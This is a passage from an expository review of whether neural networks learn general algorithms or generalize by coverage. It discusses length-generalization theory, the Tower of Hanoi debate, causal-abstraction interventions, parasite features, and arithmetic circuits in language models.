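The conjecture fit the seven tasks in the main experiments. Counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a sequence without repeats have short programs, and models extended all four to longer inputs. To copy a sequence without repeats, a model can look up the symbol it just wrote in the original sequence and write the one that follows. If symbols repeat, that symbol may appear in several places, so the model has to keep track of positions. Models failed on longer inputs when copying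 sequences with repeats, and also in ordinary addition and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even).

The conjecture also led to changes that helped models add longer numbers. When a model writes the units digit of a sum first, it can work out each carry from the digit it has just written, which makes the program much shorter. With this format and labeled digits, most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible carries. Left-to-right addition also extended to long carries once the training data contained many of them, as the third condition implies.

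Still, Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict success and don't claim that a trained network contains the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that large, randomly initialized transformers are likely to mix many computations together, so a short program for a task probably doesn't make the task easy to learn. The sorting study supports this view, since many of its models learned something that failed on longer lists even though sorting has a one-line RASP-L program.

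Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved part of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner is given the correct answers for all inputs up to length n/2. It then chooses a transformer that fits them and is nearly the simplest by a particular measure. Suppose one fixed transformer-like procedure can solve the task at every length, using position only in certain limited ways. Then for all large enough n, the chosen transformer is correct on every input up to length n. Only finitely many procedures are simple enough to be chosen, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so long enough training inputs rule out all the wrong ones.

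The theorem doesn't specify how long the inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) calls the required length the length complexity of a class of tasks, and shows that an upper bound on it can be computed only if an algorithm can always decide whether two programs in the class are equivalent. Yang and colleagues then proved that no such algorithm exists for C-RASP, a precisely defined relative of RASP-L, even when programs have only two layers of counting.

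Their proof gives quus a mathematical form. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, they construct a program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If it has one, the program still rejects every string too short to contain a solution. If a computable length limit existed, one could test every string up to that limit and learn whether the equation has a solution. But mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

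Networks on real hardware store numbers with fixed precision, which can limit how they fail on longer inputs. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two fixed-precision transformers without position codes agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. A machine that compares the two has a finite number of states and can never return to one it has left. If the transformers disagree on any string, they must therefore disagree on one no longer than the machine's longest chain of states. So if a transformer of this kind can carry out the correct rule, another can't follow that rule on every string up to length C and then fail on longer ones, and a finite test can prove that it has learned the rule.

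This guarantee is hard to use in practice because the known limits on C grow very quickly with network size, and the test would have to include every string up to that length. Henry and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates errors. If the training strings are long enough and a network is wrong on at most a share ε of random ones, it is wrong on less than 3ε of random strings of any greater maximum length. But crowded or other unusual inputs may make up a tiny share of random strings, so this result doesn't rule out failures on them.

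Even when theory guarantees that a transformer will eventually succeed, it may need a prohibitive amount of data. C-RASP can express parity for strings with at most k 1s, for any fixed k, so the theory predicts success, but transformers fail at k = 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by calculating an upper limit on how many examples are needed. The limit grows exponentially with k for this task, but only polynomially for checking whether a string has more than k 1s, which transformers learn much better. These limits show that the failure is compatible with the theory, but they don't prove that parity needs so much data.

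Longer examples can help more than additional ones. In the worst case that Henry and colleagues analyze, only one of the sᶜ strings of length C reveals the behavior that matters, where s is the number of symbols. With two symbols and C = 20, that is about one string in a million, but a far larger share of longer strings reveal it.

### Success at any size with little new data

Davidovich and Ringel offer a definition that allows for some retraining. They say that a transformer has algorithmically captured a task if, for any small error rate, it can reach that error rate at every size T above some starting size T₀ in two stages. It first trains on a fixed number of examples of size up to T₀. For each larger size T, it may then train on at most

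$$C_0\log\frac{T}{T_0}$$

more examples of size up to T, where C₀ is a constant. If T₀ is 10, the allowance for problems of size 100,000 is only twice the allowance for size 1,000. A model that had to relearn the task at each size would usually need far more.

These tests allow new data because attention becomes diluted as inputs grow. A key that scores 10 gets nearly all the weight against one key that scores 0, but only half against 22,000 of them. A correct procedure may therefore need small adjustments at larger sizes. The same logarithmic effect makes repeated numbers hard in the minimum-finding task.

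In their experiments, the amount of new data grew about logarithmically with problem size for sorting and for finding what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol. For matching short strings, it did so on average, though individual runs varied. It grew much faster for finding shortest paths through a network, for a related maximum-flow problem, and for parsing sentences with a formal grammar. The largest problems were up to about 300 times the size of the smallest. The definition of capture covers every size, so results like these can support a claim of capture but can't establish it.

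Davidovich and Ringel intend the definition to separate learning the logic of a task from "statistical interpolation", but their own results don't fully separate the two. They analyze transformers of infinite width, which under one standard form of training are kernel predictors with a fixed similarity measure. They prove that such a predictor cannot capture a task if every reliable method for it takes much more than T³ steps, but they don't rule out that it captures easier tasks. If it did, it would meet their definition of having learned an algorithm while predicting new cases by comparing them with stored ones.

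### Failures and successes that mislead

A model can fail on larger problems for reasons that have little to do with the procedure it learned. Many transformers use a separate learned vector for each position in the text. If no training text reaches position 60, training never adjusts that position's vector, and the model may fail there whatever procedure it has learned. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by packing several problems into each training text and shifting them so that training reached every position. Even so, their counting models failed on longer sequences when all the training sequences had the same length. Gatmiry and colleagues used no position codes, and their two-stage models extended to long lists after training only on lists of 16.

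Numerical precision is another possible cause. One way to compute parity in a single pass is to add up all the 1s and check whether the total is odd, but a network with limited precision can't reliably distinguish 1,000,000 from 1,000,001. A network with this weakness may still have learned the rule. People who know how to add still make mistakes in very long sums, and Zhou and colleagues expect some decline in any trained network because of noise and limited precision. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) argues that any accuracy below 100% on a task like addition proves that the model has learned something other than the rule, which seems too strict.

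The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. If a model has the right procedure but sometimes executes a step incorrectly, it should make errors on all kinds of problem, and its error rate should rise steadily with the number of steps. A model with the wrong procedure should fail mostly on particular kinds of problem, as happened with crowded lists in the sorting study.

Success on longer inputs can also be misleading. Wei built a network that applies one small rule at every position, using only nearby positions, and repeats it until nothing changes. After training on 16-digit sums, it added million-digit numbers without error. Each column has two digits and possibly a carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and a modest number of 16-digit sums contains them all. If we count two columns as similar whenever they have the same digits and carry, regardless of position,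 every column in a million-digit sum has an exact match in training. The coverage account therefore also predicts this success, although it leaves out the repetition that passes carries from column to column.

Wei's network learned the column rule from examples. But it was designed on the assumption that the same rule applies to every column, so its generalization from 16 digits to a million is weaker evidence about what it learned than it seems. The linear model that added 5,000 and 7,000 after training on two small sums is a more extreme example of this.

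Much of the success in this field depends on building the right assumption into the network. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig and Vasileiou, 2026) gives conditions under which a network that passes messages between connected points can train on small problems and provably approximate the right answers at any size. The results cover shortest paths, the task on which Davidovich and Ringel's transformers needed more and more data. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on longer inputs when a transformer repeats its layers more often for harder problems. But the right general design isn't always enough. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes networks that were built to follow a sorting algorithm step by step but learned to produce the final answer without following the steps. They extended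 well to longer lists only with further guidance toward the correct step.

Training on a procedure's steps gives a learner more information than training on its answers alone. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) cites a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold that no learner can identify every computable function from input-output examples, even with an unlimited number of them. It therefore trains a model on records of what a procedure does at each step, and proves that the resulting model is correct for inputs of any length. Where such a proof is possible, it removes the need to infer from a finite test that the model has learned a general rule.

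### Written steps, code and the Tower of Hanoi

Writing out intermediate steps reduced the data that models needed on tasks made of parts, and it can also help with longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues found that models computing parity in a single pass did no better than chance on strings only slightly longer than those in training. When models wrote down the running result after each 1, the text served as memory between steps, and most models trained on strings of more than 35 symbols succeeded at 50. But when the task was to find the most common symbol, writing steps in a format that looks natural to people made performance on longer inputs worse, because the steps needed a more complicated program.

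Researchers disagreed in 2025 about what written steps can reveal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short recursive procedure solves it for any number of disks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked language models trained to reason in writing to list every move. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew, and giving them the procedure didn't prevent this. Shojaee and colleagues took this failure as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

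Alex Lawsen objected in a reply that the test did not separate reasoning from the length of the answer. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for 15. The largest puzzles therefore needed answers longer than the models could write, and some models wrote that they were stopping the list of moves for that reason. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, the models wrote correct ones.

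The objection holds for the largest puzzles, but some models failed on puzzles whose solutions should have fit. Occasional slips could explain some of these failures. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it solves seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 15 disks practically never. A graph of these figures would look like a collapse, even though the model would be following the same procedure at every size. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the chance of an error stays the same from move to move, because total accuracy alone can't distinguish slips from a missing procedure.

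The programs aren't conclusive evidence either. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have memorized the code. A correct program also only has to state the procedure, because the computer running it tracks the disks and makes the moves. A model that can run code may therefore succeed at 15 disks even if the network itself can't carry out the procedure at that size.

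## Tests that look inside the network

A model's answers often don't reveal which procedure it follows. The program that looked up sums by their totals, for example, gave the same answers as an ordinary adding program for every total in its memory until someone changed a stored answer. Researchers can run a similar test on a neural network by overwriting an internal state and seeing what the network then outputs.

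Access to a network's internal states is not enough, though. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists who can record and alter brain activity without limit, and note that many authors think such scientists would still be far from understanding thought. A network's states are lists of numbers, so someone has to work out which of them, if any, represent the steps of an algorithm.

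### Copying a state from one run into another

In the hierarchical-equality task, the input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this has three steps:

1. Check whether the first pair matches, and call the result B₁.
2. Check whether the second pair matches, and call the result B₂.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

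Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that solves the task for objects coded as 0 or 1. For inputs x₁ to x₄, its first hidden layer has four units:

$$\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad \max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad \max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad \max(0,x_4-x_3).$$

The first two units are both 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The last two do the same for the second pair. Later layers combine the four values into an answer. To test whether the first two units play the part of B₁, we can copy them from one run into another:

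1. Run the network on 1, 1, 1, 0. Only the first pair matches, so the units are (0, 0, 1, 0) and the answer is "no".
2. Run it on 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the second pair matches, so the units are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer is again "no".
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the first two units with their values from the second run. The units are now (1, 0, 1, 0).
4. Make the matching change in the algorithm. B₁ is now "different" and B₂ is still "different", so they agree and the algorithm's answer is "yes".
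5. Check the network's answer, which is also "yes".

Both original answers were "no", so copying an answer across can't have produced the "yes". The units carried the result of one comparison, and the rest of the network used that result as the algorithm requires.

If every intervention of this kind has the effect the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers test many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions that have the predicted effect.

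Trained networks are rarely so tidy. When researchers trained a network on this task, they found no set of individual units that matched B₁ or B₂, but they did find a match after rotating the layer's representation space. The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible function φ that turns a layer's vector h into new coordinates. The intervention then swaps only the coordinates assigned to B₁ and converts the result back:

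$$h_{\text{new}}=\phi^{-1}\bigl(\,[\phi(h_{\text{source}})]_{B_1},\ [\phi(h_{\text{base}})]_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

Researchers alter the base run by copying in a state from the source run. A method called distributed alignment search leaves the network unchanged and adjusts φ by gradient descent until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

### Any network can match any algorithm

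This search looks for a map that makes the algorithm fit, so a sufficiently flexible map might fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always happen under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different vectors in every layer, so the network loses no information about its input.
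3. In every layer, each possible output has some vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

If the alignment map is unrestricted, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of every such network, as long as the interventions only copy states that real inputs can produce. Roughly, this is because a complicated enough map can identify the input behind any vector and then send the swapped coordinates to a vector that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map itself carries out the algorithm, just as the similarity score D in the mimicry argument already contained the rule. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say the proof relies on a form of extreme overfitting.

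The problem is older than neural network research. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost any object runs almost any program if one can match physical states to the program's states freely enough. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the object to respond correctly to hypothetical changes. Causal abstraction includes that requirement, but the theorem shows that the requirement alone doesn't solve the problem.

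The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, because the fifth assumption excludes them, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. On hierarchical equality, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in untrained networks with random parameters. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match checks the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but flexible maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was 100% for untrained models.

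The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map the researchers tried on the equality task. In theory a map that works must exist, and they suspect that the ones they tried were too small.

### Control and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. They consider a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four objects and also checks whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result of that check. A suitable change of variables turns this circuit into the three-step algorithm. But overwriting a value isn't enough to imitate setting B₁ to "different"; one has to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it checks whether the second pair differs.

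Many people would deny that this circuit follows the three steps. Geiger and colleagues accept that it implements them, because the map lets an experimenter control the circuit in every way the algorithm describes. But they argue that this can be true without explaining much. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that.

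Their example is a child who solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also solve it with arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the internal state we had matched to B₂ represents, at best, sameness "within some limited domain".

That conclusion matters for the coverage account because a network whose state for "same" works only on the kinds of object it saw in training carries out the algorithm only on cases its training data covers. Such a network would get a perfect score on an intervention test that uses only familiar objects, so a test to separate the two accounts has to include objects that the training data doesn't cover.

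Geiger and colleagues also discuss networks that almost match an algorithm. If a network treats one mismatched pair as matching, then strictly speaking it implements the algorithm with an exception for that pair, which resembles quus. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for example if it predicts more or if the larger system treats the deviation as an error to correct. This is reasonable, but it means that the choice between a rule and a rule with exceptions depends partly on what the explanation is for.

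### Parasite features

Allowing only simple maps doesn't fully solve this problem. Most researchers already use only linear maps, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even these can find variables that a network doesn't use.

In a simplified version of their example, a layer has two numbers. The first is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second controls the verb, which is "is" if the number is negative and "are" if it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so the model correctly continues both with "is".

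An experimenter now chooses a diagonal direction at 45° to both axes and copies only the position along it from the woman's run into the man's. The two vectors differ by 2 along the first axis, so the copy adds 1 to each number and gives (0, 0.5). The model now outputs "are". This happens because the diagonal connects two unrelated directions, but the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found one for this rule in a real language model with a billion parameters.

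Their other main case is more worrying because many people would expect to find the variable involved. Someone who adds by the school method has to track whether to carry a 1. If a model has a state for this, copying "no carry" from 18+11 into 27+64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not reliably produce this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, but a slightly more flexible map that also stretched and skewed two of the rotated coordinates could do so.

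Three findings suggest that the model doesn't use this variable. The direction that separated problems with a carry from problems without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. The same carry information could also change answers by amounts other than 10, which no method of addition needs. Removing the two dimensions lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one, so the small drop isn't conclusive, but together the three findings make a strong case. They don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model.

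Each limit on the map therefore restores only part of the distinction. In the task with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so requiring linearity rules out the empty matches in untrained networks. But it would also miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly. One could prefer simpler maps without requiring linearity, but nobody has a principled rule for how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Requiring the map to work on new inputs is a better safeguard. A map that Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted with one set of names failed when they tested it with another. The parasite features, however, worked on test sentences and sums that weren't used to fit the map.

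Removing a supposed variable tests whether the network needs it. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a two-way version of this test on small models trained on modular arithmetic. Keeping only five wave-like components of a layer's activity preserved the models' performance, and removing just those five destroyed it. A variable that passes both tests and also predicts behavior on new kinds of input is unlikely to be an artifact of the map.

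### Several circuits for one behavior

Even without flexible maps, a network can have more than one good explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR on two bits. The network was so small that they could check every circuit, meaning every part that might compute XOR on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR.

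They then worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching for each inside the network. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they increased the hidden layers from two to five units.

XOR on two bits is an extreme case, because a table with four entries covers the whole task. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer possible explanations for each gate, although the decline stopped at about four gates. Size alone doesn't seem to remove the ambiguity, since the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

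Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict and control a network. Choosing between the coverage and algorithmic accounts requires more than prediction and control, but less than a unique explanation. Two circuits can use different gates and still work on exactly the same inputs, so which one is correct matters for this choice only if one would keep working beyond the training data and the other would not.

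### Clock and Pizza

Small networks trained on modular addition provide an example of such disagreements. *The Clock and the Pizza* compares two kinds of transformer that had learned to add numbers with wraparound at 59. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles. Transformers with standard attention seemed to add the two angles, a Fourier method that the paper calls the Clock. Transformers with constant attention weights seemed to use a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

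A network that uses the Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers it is adding. On an ordinary clock face, 1+3 and 8+8 both make 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 8 and 8 is 8. Since 2 and 8 are opposite each other, both midpoints lie on the same line through the center. The same is true of every pair with that total, so the network can get the answer by finding the line, like finding a slice of pizza.

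The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals are 8 and 10. At the center, all the lines meet and the midpoint says nothing about the answer. The two methods therefore give a candidate answer c different scores. With w for the angle between neighboring numbers, they are

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

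The extra factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and falls to 0 when they are opposite. Measurements on one network of each kind fit this difference:

| | Standard attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's responses to small changes in the two numbers | 33% | 99% |
| Independence of the right answer's score from the gap between the numbers (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
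| Accuracy using only three circles | 100% | 91% |

A Pizza network with a single circle solves only about a third of the problems, and it fails completely when the numbers are certain distances apart. Additional circles help because they arrange the numbers differently, so numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The errors at these distances follow directly from the procedure, whereas a coverage account based on nearby sums gives no reason to expect them. This is good evidence that the network uses some procedure, even if the exact description of that procedure is in doubt.

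The description is in doubt. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalyzed the original trained networks by grouping the neurons that respond to the same frequency. In both kinds of network, the combined input to these neurons formed the flat disc that the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that the two designs learn the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

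*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same case more abstractly. It describes both networks as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Similarly, each group of neurons favors a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer is in every set.

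So whether these networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on how detailed the description is. Networks that combine clues in the same way may still extract each clue differently. Either way, each network's method uses the structure of the entire number circle.

### A bag of heuristics

General language models look messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four of them answer problems such as 226 − 68. Their main example was Llama3-8B, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. By copying internal states between runs, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. The layers in the later half of the model did most of the calculation, and each needed only about 200 of its neurons, or 1.5%.

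Most of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded to a feature of one number, such as whether it was even. Nikankin and colleagues defined several types of rule in advance and assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type.

They then tested whether the model relied on these rules. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which their rule applied, and by less on other problems. In a second test, they took a problem and disabled neurons whose rules applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public records of its training, disabling 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage of training they examined. The same set of rules had developed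 gradually, and they found no sign that it had replaced an earlier mechanism.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a robust algorithm and memorization. The model hasn't stored each problem with its answer, but it has no single sequence of steps that always works. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes weren't caused by too few rules applying. Instead, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer less support, and some neurons failed to respond to problems that fit their rule.

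### Circles in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports more orderly arithmetic in three models of similar size, which represent numbers on a helix (a combination of circles and a straight line) and add them by the Clock method. The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds when a result ends in 8 follows a simple rule but also responds to one position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers.

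In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested what Llama 3.1 8B does with such circles. The model represents the months as a circle, but it works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant state from the run for 6+8 into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the state from a question about months into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14 and never named a month.

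The circle of months is a real and orderly part of the model's representation, but the model doesn't calculate the answer there. Only interventions could reveal this, because the circle is plainly visible in the recorded vectors. An explanation of generalization by closeness in representation space could therefore rely on a space that the model doesn't use to calculate the answer. A defender of the coverage account, for example, might well choose the circle to measure similarity.

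The same 28 neurons in one layer carried out the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fell into groups that each computed the sum for a different repeating period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Chang and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could add two abilities to coverage. One was reusing an operation across tasks, which this ordinary pretrained model does. The interventions also showed that some wrong answers followed a correct addition, which the answers alone would not have revealed. Among questions about months that the model got wrong, such as 20 months after October, it had still computed the right sum (here, 30) in 63% of the interventions, but had failed to convert it into a month.

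Models differ in how much they rely on circles. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's representation space that controls its numerical answers. The directions most closely aligned with repeating waves accounted for 84% of that control in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B, a model that reads both text and images.

Juan and colleagues then tested whether Gemma4-12B represents a result in the same way when a problem is given as text and as an image. When they applied the directions found for text to images, or the reverse, they recovered only 53% of the effect for the same operation. A single rotation and rescaling raised this to 91% on problems they had not used to fit the rotation, and an unrestricted linear map raised it only to 96%. The model evidently uses a common structure for numbers, oriented differently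 for each kind of input. But they measured the state just before the model wrote its answer, so the experiment shows how the model represents a result rather than how it computes it.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on addition. Whether they developed wave-like structure depended on how they split numbers into tokens. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the training method affected which kind of representation emerged.

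### Do partial rules add up to an algorithm?

Several partial rules can together determine an answer that none of them gives alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favors results between 150 and 180, another favors results that end in 8, and a third favors results that leave 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer. The Chinese remainder method, an undisputed algorithm, works in the same way.

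A collection of rules can also be much more compact than a table. About 500,000 sums of two whole numbers have a total of 1,000 or less, but Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for addition uses about 3,200 important neurons in the later layers. By Hu and colleagues' standard, which requires a manageable number of unit rules, the circuit looks more like a procedure than a store of cases. The rules don't need to run in a fixed order to count as an algorithm, since many ordinary algorithms combine the results of independent checks.

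The bag of heuristics is a weaker candidate for an algorithm because its rules are unreliable and tied to a range. In the Chinese remainder method, each remainder is always correct, so combining them is guaranteed to work. In Llama3-8B, some neurons miss cases that fit their rule, and the model then gets the right answer only if other neurons support it strongly enough. A rule for results between 150 and 180 also doesn't apply to results between 1,150 and 1,180. The model would need new neurons for those, whereas the school method needs only another column.

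The cases a neuron misses could provide a sharper test. If a neuron for even numbers fails mainly on numbers that were rare in training, the coverage account explains its limits, even though the neuron follows a rule elsewhere. If its failures are unrelated to the training data, the model has a general rule that it applies imprecisely. The answer might differ for models that process numbers one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues note that the methods people use depend on separating a number into digits, which the models they studied don't do when they take it as input.
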